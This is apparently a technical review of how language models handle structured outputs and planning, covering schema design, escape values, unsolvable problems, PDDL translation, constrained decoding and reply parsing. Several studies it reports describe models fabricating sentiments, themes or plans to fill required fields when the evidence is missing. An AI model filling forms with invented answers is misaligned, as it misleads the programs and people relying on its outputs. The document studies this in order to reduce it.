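|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
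| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 3B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in all but one of its prose replies, and used the escape value every time it had one. With required fields, it fabricated an answer in all 40 trials, for example by calling opinion "mixed" and listing three themes. It recognised the missing evidence in the other two formats, so failing to notice the gap probably doesn't explain the fabrication.

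In the required-fields format, no honest answer fits the schema, so the 100% figures mainly measure how often a model fills in the fields instead of breaking the format.

The format also made much less difference to most of the other models. On average, the nine open models fabricated reactions in 91% of prose replies, 94% of replies with escape values and 100% of replies with required fields. Gemma 4 26B's rate fell from 88% to 60% with the escape value, so Usman's claim that all nine ignored it is too strong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fabricated about as often in every format.

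In another study, models often guessed even though they could answer in prose. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed a key detail from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. Across the complete and incomplete questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think".

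### Models that broke the form

Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated answers in 0% of trials with required fields because it refused in prose, as described earlier. When the schema had escape values, it fabricated an answer in 58% of trials. An escape value can therefore increase fabrication in a model that would otherwise have refused, perhaps because the form then looks possible to fill in.

Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of its 53 trials with required fields. Usman concludes that training matters more than size, since the smallest and largest Claude models mostly refused and the middle one didn't.

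Whether a model fabricates also depends on the subject. Usman repeated the test with 20 customer-support tickets that had details such as priority and call length but no transcript of the call. GPT-5.5 again fabricated an answer every time the fields were required and never otherwise. None of the three Claude models fabricated anything in any format, although Sonnet had done so in 90% or more of the social-media trials. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't just refusing all such forms.

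### Closed lists and free text

GPT-5.5's fabrications on the tickets were mostly in one field:

| Required field | Type | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

In the free-text quote field, GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the model "quotes customers it never heard". A model can't add such a disclaimer when it has to choose a sentiment from a closed list.

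The sentiment may also be closer to a guess than to an invention. One ticket had a high priority and three earlier contacts, which is some evidence for "frustrated". But the program that reads the field gets the same value whether the sentiment is a weak guess or is based on the customer's words.

A developer can check for this risk before running anything by looking in the schema for required fields that accept only a fixed list of values, with no option such as "unknown". A plan schema that lists the 18 possible actions and requires at least one has this problem, because when the model can't determine the plan, any reply that fits the schema is a guess.

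### Escape values and instructions that models ignore

Usman also used constrained decoding on five open models, with 40 trials each. Without an escape value, the models fabricated answers in 98% to 100% of trials, which the design made almost inevitable. In the more useful test, which allowed the escape value, all five still fabricated answers every time, and none used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the reaction.

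Two of the models did use the escape value for a fourth field, the level of controversy, 12 times in total. Usman takes this to mean that models use it only where doing so has no downside. Twelve cases are thin evidence for that, and a simpler explanation is that it is easier to guess a mood than a level of controversy from counts of likes and replies. Either way, these models didn't use the escape value where it mattered, even though it was allowed.

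In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 stopped fabricating and returned `null` in every field, which a strict schema check would presumably have rejected. This test had only 10 trials per model.

The study has a single author and covers two subjects, with artificial inputs in English. A result of 0 fabrications in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. Usman ran the GPT and Claude models through their makers' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Those instructions might have encouraged the models to complete a form, though Usman argues that they could only have reduced the effect. GPT-5.5's change from 2% to 100% is far too large to be chance, but the study can't show how common such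 a change is for other models and tasks.

### Invented tools and objects in plans

A model can hallucinate in a plan by including an action, tool or object that doesn't exist. *Agent Planning Benchmark* sorts planning errors into six types: misunderstood goals, incomplete plans, broken constraints, faulty logic, misused tools and hallucination. Hallucination covers nonexistent tools, unsupported facts and results that the plan uses before they are available.

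The benchmark also has 400 tasks with no valid plan, which a model should refuse. The next table gives results for 6 of the 12 models. The first two columns of figures show how often a language-model judge found hallucination, and the others show how often the model refused.

| Model | Hallucination, whole plan | Hallucination, next step | Refused: contradictory demands | Refused: missing information | Refused: missing tool | Refused: missing image |
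|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.7% | 0.3% | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 1.7% | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 2.1% | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 25.5% | 2.4% | 72% | 11% | 7% | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 32.8% | 1.3% | 61% | 10% | 2% | 44% |

Hallucination was more common when models wrote a whole plan than when they chose only the next step. Models had to output only JSON in both tasks, so this requirement doesn't explain the difference. A whole plan has many more steps that can go wrong, and the model has to write it without seeing the results of any of them.

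In the benchmark's format for whole plans, when a step needs the output of an earlier one, the model describes that output, for example as "the list of frames returned from Step 1". If the schema required the actual value, the model could fill in the field only by making one up.

The hallucination figures probably miss some fabrications. In one of the benchmark's examples, a step is described as extracting the last digits of an account number, but its input already contains those digits, which no earlier step produced. The benchmark classifies this as faulty logic, but it is a fabrication under the definition used here.

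*AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses the term "ghost tool" for a call to a nonexistent tool and lists it among the failures to test in future versions. A schema can block invented tool names, but if the plan needs a missing tool, the model still has to decline or misuse another tool.

### Problems with no valid plan

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning problems, ten of which had no solution. Some of the impossible Blocksworld problems required a circular tower, such as A on B, B on C and C on A. The final reply had to be either a list of actions or the flag `UNSOLVABLE`, so models could report that a problem had no solution without breaking the format.

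The models rarely used the flag for unsolvable problems. They recognised an unsolvable problem in 22 of 240 replies, and 13 of those were for the same problem, in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up. When the models acted step by step instead of writing a plan, they recognised 10 of 120. They wrongly flagged a solvable problem only once in 1,440 attempts.

Asking the four models to reason before writing the plan raised the number of unsolvable problems they recognised from 2 in 40 to 6 in 40. These were older models without a separate reasoning stage, such as GPT-4o. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) also reports that every model it tested had difficulty recognising unsolvable problems.

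*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) tested models on the same tasks with and without a way to decline. A model had to craft an item in Minecraft within 30 steps, and some versions of the test let it end the attempt with an action called `impossible`. About 17% of the tasks were impossible.

When recipe look-ups were available, adding an action for declaring a task impossible lowered Llama 3.1 8B's success on solvable tasks from 22% to 12%, because the model declared about 85% of tasks impossible. The larger Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 67% to 65%. A version of the 8B model that Dagan and colleagues had fine-tuned on successful plans never used the action. Developers who fine-tune a model only on correct plans may therefore be training it never to declare a task impossible.

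Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested newer models on 1,036 tasks from which they had removed a necessary tool. They instructed the models to reply only with `STOP` and the name of whatever was missing. GPT-5.5 attempted the task anyway in 23.5% of cases on average, and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. A manual check suggested that about 5% of the tasks were still solvable, so a few of these attempts were justified.

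GPT-5.5 had used the escape value every time in Usman's test. The results may differ because a missing tool is harder to notice than missing comments. The comments' absence is obvious from the input, but a model can notice a missing tool only by working out what the task requires. In line with this, Cheng and colleagues found that models carried on less often when one model planned the task and another executed it. The best pair carried on in only 2.6% of cases.

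None of these planning studies isolates the effect of the output format on fabrication. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues always allowed the flag, and Dagan and colleagues measured success and stopping but not invented actions. The standard prompt for whole plans in *Agent Planning Benchmark* has no field for a refusal and states that the task is solvable. If the unsolvable tasks used the same prompt, a model had to contradict that statement to give the right answer.

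A direct test would have models answer the same unsolvable problems in three formats: prose, a plan schema with an escape value, and a plan schema without one. GPT-5.5's results on social-media posts are a reason to expect an effect, but they don't show that it occurs with plans.

### A plan schema with room for an honest answer

For the three-block problem, a schema with a status field could look like this, with `...` standing for the other 15 actions:

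```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": { "type": "string" },
    "status": { "enum": ["solved", "unsolvable", "not_determined"] },
    "plan": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": { "enum": ["pick-up A", "pick-up B", ..., "stack C B"] },
      "maxItems": 20
    }
  },
  "required": ["reason", "status", "plan"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The correct replies would then depend on the problem:

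| Problem | `status` | `plan` |
|---|---|---|
| The original problem | `solved` | The six actions |
| The goal also requires C on A | `unsolvable` | Empty list |
| The prompt leaves out where B is | `not_determined` | Empty list |

The `reason` field comes first so that a model without a separate reasoning stage can do some reasoning before it outputs a status. The schema still allows contradictions, such as `solved` with an empty plan, so the program should check that the status and plan agree.

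A planner can check a claim that the three-block problem is unsolvable by searching all 22 possible states, including those in which the hand holds a block. It can't supply a missing fact, such as where B is, so someone would have to look that up. The prompt should therefore specify whether `not_determined` also covers problems the model failed to solve, because a conventional planner could take over those.

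The number prompt can allow a word such as `UNKNOWN` instead. A special number such as `-1` is riskier, because a parser that deletes everything except digits would turn it into 1. A benchmark's scoring program also has to accept whichever value the prompt allows, unlike the one that marked every reply to the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles as wrong.

### When a refusal looks like a crash

Usman uses "refusal tax" for the problems caused when a parser reports honest refusals, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's, as errors. In the social-media test, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both fabrication and broken formatting.

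Retrying can make things worse because it gives the model more chances to invent an answer that the parser will accept. Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated an answer in 13% of its trials with required fields. Suppose a program makes up to three attempts and accepts the first reply that fits the schema. If the attempts are independent and no honest reply fits, it will accept a fabrication about a third of the time:

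```
1 − 0.87³ ≈ 0.34
```

Claude Opus 4.8 handled the support tickets more usefully. It returned valid JSON with its own fields, which gave a status of `insufficient_data` and a reason. A strict schema check would reject this reply, but software can parse it and recognise it as a refusal. Usman recommends training models to give machine-readable refusals like this when they can't fill in a required field honestly.

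Encouraging refusals also has a drawback, as seen with the smaller Llama model in Minecraft. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports a small test of three older GPT models. An instruction to abstain without enough evidence eliminated fabrication in two of them, but each of those two also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered.

A refusal can save money as well. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it recognised a missing tool and stopped, and about 6,000 when it carried on and failed. A refusal can also stop a robot from reaching for block B in a place the model invented. A developer who can't add an escape value can still send refusals to a person instead of retrying them.

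## Can a plan be forced to be executable as well as well formed?

Software can force every action in a plan to be legal, but only according to rules and a starting state that someone supplies. A format grammar contains neither, so it accepts `pick-up A` as the first action of the three-block plan even though C is on top of A.

Of the 18 possible actions, only `unstack C A` and `pick-up B` are legal at the start. After `unstack C A`, the hand holds C, and the legal actions are `put-down C`, `stack C A` and `stack C B`. To allow only legal actions, the software has to keep a record of where the blocks are and update it after every action. There are three main ways to use such a record.

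| Approach | What it guarantees | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the finished plan and ask again | Every accepted plan is legal and reaches the goal | Action rules, starting state and goal | The model may never write an acceptable plan |
| Translate the problem into PDDL and run a planner | The plan solves the translated problem | A correct translation | The translation may describe a different problem |
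| Constrain actions during generation | Every action is legal | Action rules, starting state and control over token choice | The plan may miss the goal |

### The errors that a format check misses

In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li and colleagues recorded which errors stopped a plan from running. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 100 tasks in BEHAVIOR, a simulator of household chores.

| Error | Plans out of 100 |
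|---|---|
| Unreadable output | 0 |
| Invented object or action | 1 |
| Wrong number of arguments | 0 |
| Missing step | 36 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 9 |
| Action that the object doesn't allow | 1 |

These errors stopped 47 plans, and a schema listing the allowed actions and objects would have caught one of them. A plan has a missing step when it leaves out something needed to meet an action's preconditions, such as opening a box before taking an item out of it. A plan that starts with `pick-up A` has the same fault. These results are from 2024, when the reasoning model o1-preview already had missing steps in only 6 of its plans.

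### Affordance scoring

SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used an early remedy called affordance scoring. The language model rates how useful each action would be, a second model estimates how likely the action is to succeed in the current state, and the software multiplies the two numbers.

This favours feasible actions but doesn't rule any out. Suppose the language model gives `pick-up A` a score of 0.70 and `unstack C A` a score of 0.10, and their estimated chances of success are 0.20 and 0.90. The products are 0.14 and 0.09, so the robot still tries to pick up A. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) similarly criticises most methods that combine language models with search, because the model proposes or rates actions but the planner still considers the same set.

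### Checking the plan and asking again

A program can instead run a validator on the finished plan, send the model an error report, such as "step 3: A isn't clear", and ask for another attempt. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that the model should propose plans and external checkers should certify them. It cites as one advantage that the checkers can cover requirements a conventional planner can't express.

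*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns that when a person who knows the answer checks the model's plans and keeps prompting it, the person may deserve the credit for the final plan. Asking "Are you sure?" only after wrong plans signals to the model each time that its plan is wrong.

The loop guarantees that any plan it returns has passed the validator, but it may return no plan. It is especially weak on unsolvable problems, because rejecting individual plans does not show that every plan would fail. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview 100 unsolvable Blocksworld problems. It recognised 27 as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. A loop would reject those 54 plans and keep asking for new ones until it reached its limit.

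A conventional planner may also make the loop unnecessary. On 600 small Blocksworld problems, o1-preview solved 97.8% and took 40 seconds on average, while the planner Fast Downward solved all of them in about 0.12 seconds each. The planner needs the same PDDL files as the validator, so a developer who has them can often skip the language model. Flawed plans can still be useful, though. Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that the planner LPG searched better when it started from plans written by language models.

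Some systems check each action before the robot performs it, instead of waiting for a whole plan. *LookPlanGraph* (Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) does this with a simulator. If the model names an object that doesn't exist, the simulator reports the error and prompts the model again. If the model tries to take an apple from a closed container, the simulator adds the missing `open` action itself, which saves a call to the model.

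Without this correction, success on 29 office tasks fell from 62% to 24%. The drop was this large partly because the scoring counted any plan containing an illegal action as a failure. But the drop also means that most of the successful plans depended on a program that knew the rules.

### Translating the problem for a planner

A language model can also translate a description of the problem into PDDL and leave the planning to a conventional planner. Any plan the planner returns is guaranteed to solve the problem as written in PDDL.

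*Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a simple version of this works, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,270 problems. Its system, NL2HTN, asks the model to fill in a Markdown template, extracts the parts with a parser, builds the PDDL files and runs a planner.

| Stage reached | All problems | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
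| Parser could read the output | 33.4% | 99 of 600 |
| Planner could load the files | 20.3% | 92 of 600 |
| Planner found a plan | 17.7% | 88 of 600 |

In Blocksworld, formatting errors caused nearly all the failures. The parser rejected five out of six outputs, but the planner usually found a plan for those that parsed. So translating problems for a planner to avoid bad plans can bring back the formatting problem at an earlier stage. The model did much worse when it also had to invent a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks, and the planner found a plan for under 1% of problems.

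The 17.7% may be too high, because a planner can find a plan for the wrong problem. Suppose the translation puts C on the table instead of on A. The planner correctly returns `pick-up B`, `stack B C`, `pick-up A`, `stack A B`, and a validator using the same files accepts the plan. In the actual problem, the third action fails because C is still on A.

The action rules can be wrong too. When Li and colleagues asked models to write each action's preconditions and effects, the models tended to omit preconditions about an object's state, such as whether it was open. These looser rules make it easier for a planner to find a plan, but the plan may not work in the simulator. Small vocabulary errors also cause problems. Onishchenko and colleagues saw a Llama model write `on` where their PDDL domain required `on-state`. With that model, the translation method solved none of their VirtualHome tasks.

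More recent systems use error messages to repair the translation. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a model writes the PDDL files and a planner tries to solve them. A coordinating model reads the logs from the planner and a validation tool, then chooses a specialised prompt to fix the problem, such as one for syntax or missing constraints. This can happen up to four times.

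| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the pipeline | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving crates between depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Delivering parcels | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Planning a trip | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

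GPT-5.4 improved greatly on the first three tasks, and Gemini had almost no room to improve. GPT-5.4's scores without help are suspiciously low, since the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% without help on the planning tasks. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been run with little or no reasoning, in which case some of the gain would have come from turning reasoning on.

The pipeline helped little with scheduling and trip planning, which mostly involve satisfying constraints rather than ordering actions. On hard versions of Sokoban, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20%. Differences of a few points mean little, because GPT-5-mini judged the plans and its scores for the same set of plans varied by up to 12 points.

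Translation is most useful when problems are large but easy to describe line by line. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the Blocksworld action rules, so they had to translate only the starting state and the goal. Gemini 3 Flash translated every problem correctly, up to 100 blocks, but when it planned directly, it solved at most 20% of problems with 30 blocks. The two scores measure different things, though. The planner ran out of time on the largest problems, so a translation counted as a success if it matched the correct file, even if the planner couldn't solve it.

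A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, translated 30% of the 100-block problems correctly in one go. It reached 100% when the software gave it one sentence at a time, which suggests that length was the difficulty.

Short descriptions of huge problems are harder to translate into PDDL. "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" is one sentence, but its PDDL version has thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues had models write a Python program that generates the PDDL file. The program stays about the same length however many blocks there are. With this method, the strongest models got every problem in the benchmark right.

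### Blocking illegal actions as the model writes

Token masking can enforce action rules if the software changes the mask after every action. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this from a PDDL model. The system lists the actions whose preconditions hold, allows only tokens that continue one of them, and updates the state when the action is complete. Every plan is executable because the first action is legal in the starting state, the software computes the resulting state, and the same argument applies to each later action.

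A legal plan can still miss the goal, so Albinhassan and colleagues add a tree search that tries different legal continuations and estimates how far each one leaves the robot from its goal. In ALFWorld, the mask and the search together solved more than 95% of the household tasks, while each alone solved under a third.

### Estimating the chance of a valid plan

Meta-Ctrl, a system that Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Meta-Ctrl*, deals with the goal differently. It builds on an earlier method called Ctrl-G, which weights each token by the chance that the complete output will satisfy the constraints:

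```
p(token | text so far, constraints met)  is proportional to

    p(token | text so far) × p(constraints will be met | text so far, token)
```

The second factor is the same quantity that grammar-aligned decoding tries to estimate, but here the constraints include the action rules and the goal as well as the format. Suppose the three-block plan may have at most eight actions. With invented numbers for the first action, the calculation looks like this:

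| First action | Model's probability | Chance of a valid plan afterwards | After masking illegal actions | After lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pick-up A` | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `pick-up B` | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| `unstack C A` | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Picking up B first is legal, but the hand must then put it straight back down to finish within eight actions. A mask for illegal actions does not account for this, while lookahead strongly favours `unstack C A`. With a limit of six actions, lookahead would give `pick-up B` a probability of zero and exclude it.

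This chance is impractical to compute exactly, so Ctrl-G estimates it by replacing the language model with a much simpler hidden Markov model, which moves between a fixed number of internal states and produces a symbol at each step. This simpler model learns its probabilities from text that the language model wrote. Because the automaton for the constraints also has a fixed number of states, Ctrl-G can combine the two and work backwards from the end of the output to calculate the chance of success from every position.

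The substitute's estimates may be inaccurate, but the errors affect only which valid continuation is chosen. If no valid continuation exists, the chance is exactly zero.

### Why Meta-Ctrl uses two automata

Ctrl-G works well for simple constraints, but a plan has to satisfy a token-level format and action-level rules at the same time. Meta-Ctrl handles them separately:

1. A syntax automaton reads tokens. It allows only well-formed output with known actions and objects.
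2. A parser turns each completed action into a single symbol, or meta-token, such as `OPEN(dishwasher)`.
3. A second automaton reads these symbols. It tracks facts such as what each hand is holding and which containers are open, rejects any action whose preconditions fail, and accepts the plan when its goals hold.
4. Before the model starts writing, the software calculates the lookahead for each automaton, for plans of up to 40 actions.
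5. At each step, it multiplies the model's probability for each token by the chance of meeting all the constraints, then picks the token with the highest result.

In the middle of an action, the software may not yet know which action the model is writing. If the text ends in `p`, the action could become `pick-up B` or `put-down C`. Meta-Ctrl therefore adds up the possibilities:

```
p(constraints met | text) = sum over each possible current action a of

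      p(a | text)
    × p(format correct | text, a)
    × p(action rules and goal met | completed actions, a)
```

The last factor depends only on the actions because Meta-Ctrl allows exactly one way to write each action, so the tokens add no information once the actions are known. Yidou-Weng and colleagues therefore call the split exact, although its probabilities are still estimates.

The split saves memory because a single automaton would need a separate state for every combination of a position in the text and a state of the world. The three blocks have 22 possible world states. If the syntax automaton had 200 states, a combined automaton would need up to 22 × 200 = 4,400, while two separate ones would need 222 in total.

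For a typical household task, a combined automaton would have 350 million states, while the separate ones have about 57,000 in total. Memory use falls from 107 terabytes to 1.6 gigabytes. This is a larger proportional drop than in the number of states, probably because the action-level calculation takes one step per action instead of one per token. The automata take about three seconds to prepare, and generation is then as fast as without constraints.

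### The household test

Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Meta-Ctrl with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 tasks from Watch-And-Help, a benchmark of simulated household chores.

| Method | Tasks completed | Subgoals met | Plans that ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0% | 2.2% | 1% |
| Syntax control only | 0% | 3.7% | 1% |
| Syntax and action control | 47% | 70.5% | 100% |

Most of the unconstrained plans were already well formed, so syntax control had little to fix. The difficulty was meeting the preconditions for each action. The researchers also ran an earlier prompting method in the same simulator, and 60 of its 100 plans failed when the robot tried to grab something, for example because its hands were full or it was in the wrong place.

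Yidou-Weng and colleagues don't explain why 53 of the constrained plans failed. Illegal actions can't be the reason, since every plan ran to the end. The plans met 70.5% of the subgoals, so many of the failed plans probably met some of theirs.

The most likely cause is that the goal in the automaton differs from the goal in the benchmark. The paper describes the automaton as accepting a plan when all "non-dropped" goals hold, which implies that it leaves some goals out. If it had included every goal exactly as the benchmark scored it, every plan it accepted would have succeeded. The guarantee therefore covers only the goals in the automaton, which may not be the whole task.

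Meta-Ctrl also falls back to syntax control alone when it finds that no plan can satisfy the automaton. This fallback probably explains few of the failures here, because plans with only syntax control almost never ran.

### How much does the language model contribute?

In another test, Yidou-Weng and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They used tasks from *Embodied Agent Interface* and an older model, Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage of plans that ran to the end.

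| Method | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3 / 23.6 | 10 / 16 |
| Language model with a syntax mask | 1.4 / 97.3 | 12 / 20 |
| Fast Downward with the benchmark's own PDDL | 47.2 / 84.6 | 13 / 37 |
| Search through the automata, no language model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 31 / 77 |
| Language model with both automata as masks | 81.7 / 87.5 | 33 / 85 |
| Full Meta-Ctrl | 90.4 / 97.7 | 34 / 89 |

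With only a syntax mask, 97.3% of the VirtualHome plans ran but 1.4% achieved anything, because the model wrote very short, useless plans. An execution rate alone can therefore be very misleading.

Most of the gain came from the automata. A simple search through them, with no language model, completed 83.8% of the VirtualHome tasks, and the full system added less than 7 points. Replacing Llama with Qwen3 8B or Gemma 3 12B also gave about 90%, although on their own Llama scored only 21.3% and the other two around 50%.

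Training the lookahead model made little difference. An untrained version with uniform probabilities completed 90.7% of the VirtualHome tasks. The training data came from the language model's own plans, which never included some necessary actions, such as plugging in an appliance, so the trained version assigned those actions low probabilities.

Fast Downward did badly because the PDDL files don't fully match what the benchmark's scoring program checks. It solved nearly every problem in the files, but many of its plans failed the test. The translation problem therefore also occurs when people write the files.

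### What people have to write down

The rules, starting state and goal for the three blocks take about a page of PDDL. For VirtualHome, Yidou-Weng and colleagues defined 36 action types, the facts to track and the rules connecting them. They built a separate pair of automata for each combination of benchmark and task type.

Much of the remaining information came from the prompts. VirtualHome prompts list each object's properties, such as whether it opens or has a plug, and 82% of the preconditions can be read from them, compared with only 24% for BEHAVIOR. To fill the gap, the researchers used BEHAVIOR's published catalogue of object types and added their own general rules. Meta-Ctrl still completed only 34% of BEHAVIOR tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 84% without constraints.

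Handwritten rules can also forbid plans that work. One added rule prevents buckets and baskets from being opened because they have no lid, but some of the benchmark's reference plans open them. In total, the rules made 17 of the 100 reference plans impossible.

On a real robot, the starting state comes from a camera. If the camera software reports that C is beside A when it is actually on top of A, the automaton will allow `pick-up A`. Yidou-Weng and colleagues ran three tabletop tasks 20 times each with a robot arm. All 60 plans were valid according to the automaton, but only 51 runs succeeded. The other 9 failed because the robot misidentified an object or couldn't carry out a movement.

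## What works when the decoder cannot be controlled?

Developers can use masking and lookahead only if they control how the software picks each token, and many don't. Sometimes they can't use structured outputs either. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use that feature with these models and should check the output in their own code. Developers without these controls can still change the prompt and the code that reads the reply, and with some models they can also do further training.

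### Wording the prompt

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. For the number prompt, that means "Reply with one integer" instead of "Do not explain". Anthropic gives no measurements to support this, and its own suggested wording for removing introductions lists phrases the model must not start with.

A positive instruction such as "one integer" does have one clear advantage: it excludes headings, code fences and explanations at once, while a ban covers only what the developer thought of. The two also work together, as in the line that the automatic prompt optimiser added for Gemma, which asked for a raw JSON object and ruled out Markdown and extra text.

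Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule. For example, a planning prompt could explain that a program will parse the whole reply as JSON, which implies that a code fence would cause an error.

An example of the exact output helps with vocabulary as well as layout. One that contains `pick-up B` shows where the hyphen goes and that the action isn't called `move`. The example should come from a different problem, because the model may copy an answer such as `6` from it. It should also appear without a code fence, since Anthropic notes that the style of a prompt can influence the style of the reply. If every example contains a plan, the model may produce one even when it should refuse, so it's worth including an example of a justified refusal.

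### A marked answer line

The prompt can let the model write freely and end with a line such as `ANSWER: 6`, instead of asking for only the number. The parser reads that line and ignores the rest, so wrapper text doesn't cause a parsing failure. This method needs one call, while reason-then-format needs two.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this layout to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no separate reasoning stage, for one move. The model reasoned in plain text and then wrote its answer after `move =` and `next_state =`. One of the shorter replies used 256 tokens, most of them to work out which disk to move.

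The method fails if the model omits the marker, as Llama 3 70B did in more than 60% of its maths replies in the test by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. It also fails if the model reaches its token limit before the last line, and hidden reasoning can count towards that limit. Anthropic warns that Claude Fable 5.2 can use up a small limit before it writes any text. A developer who expects `6` and sets a limit of 10 tokens may therefore get an empty reply.

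### Stop sequences and pre-filling

A stop sequence is a piece of text that ends the reply as soon as the model writes it. With a line break as the stop sequence, the model would answer the number prompt with `6` and stop before the explanation on the next line. A stop sequence does not remove text before the answer. It can also cut off the answer, for example if the stop sequence is three backticks and the model opens with a code fence. Services usually leave the stop sequence out of the reply, so a program that stops at `]}` has to add those characters back.

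Developers can prevent text before the answer by pre-filling, which means writing the start of the model's reply themselves. Anthropic used to recommend this in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* as a way to skip introductions and enforce JSON.

Developers can combine the two methods. A DeepSeek example reproduced in Apidog's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* starts the reply with the opening fence of a Python code block and uses the closing fence as the stop sequence, so only the code remains.

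Pre-filling controls only the beginning of the output, so the model can still continue with `move C table`. It also keeps the model from first reasoning visibly or pointing out that the prompt doesn't say where B is. Like masking, it may therefore replace an honest refusal with a fabricated answer.

Fewer services allow pre-filling than before:

- **Anthropic:** Claude 4.6 and later models reject such requests with an error. Anthropic still allows it for earlier models, which include Claude Haiku 4.5.
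- **OpenAI:** A reply in the forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* states that OpenAI doesn't allow it.
- **DeepSeek:** DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers it as a beta feature, through a setting called `prefix`.
- **Mistral:** LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists Mistral as supporting it. The same list includes Anthropic without mentioning that newer Claude models reject it.
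- **Hosts of open models:** Huawei Cloud offered it for some models in August 2026, including DeepSeek-V3.2.

For developers who relied on pre-filling, Anthropic recommends structured outputs or direct instructions, along with code that removes any introduction that still gets through.

### Reading the reply

A good parser is tolerant about what surrounds the answer and strict about the answer itself. It can work in this order:

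1. Check why the reply ended. If it reached the token limit, don't try to read it.
2. Remove surrounding spaces and code fences.
3. Find the marked answer, and reject the reply if there are none or several.
4. Check the fields, types and action names against the schema.
5. Run the validator.

In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) used a similar approach to test 256 models on 20 short instructions. Their program first looked for an exact match, then allowed for differences in spacing, quotation marks and code fences, which don't change the answer.

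Adding missing brackets is riskier. Suppose the model reaches its token limit after `{"plan": ["unstack C A", "put-down C"`. A repair program can add `]}` and get a valid object with two legal actions. The validator then reports that the plan misses the goal, which looks like a planning error even though the cause was the token limit.

If a reply contains two different answers, the second may be a correction, or the model may have gone back to an earlier mistake. Asking again usually takes little effort.

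### How much a retry helps

As calculated earlier, one independent retry raises format compliance from 99% to 99.99% per call, so about 99.5% of 50-call runs have no format failure. One call in a hundred needs a retry, which adds 1% to the total number of calls.
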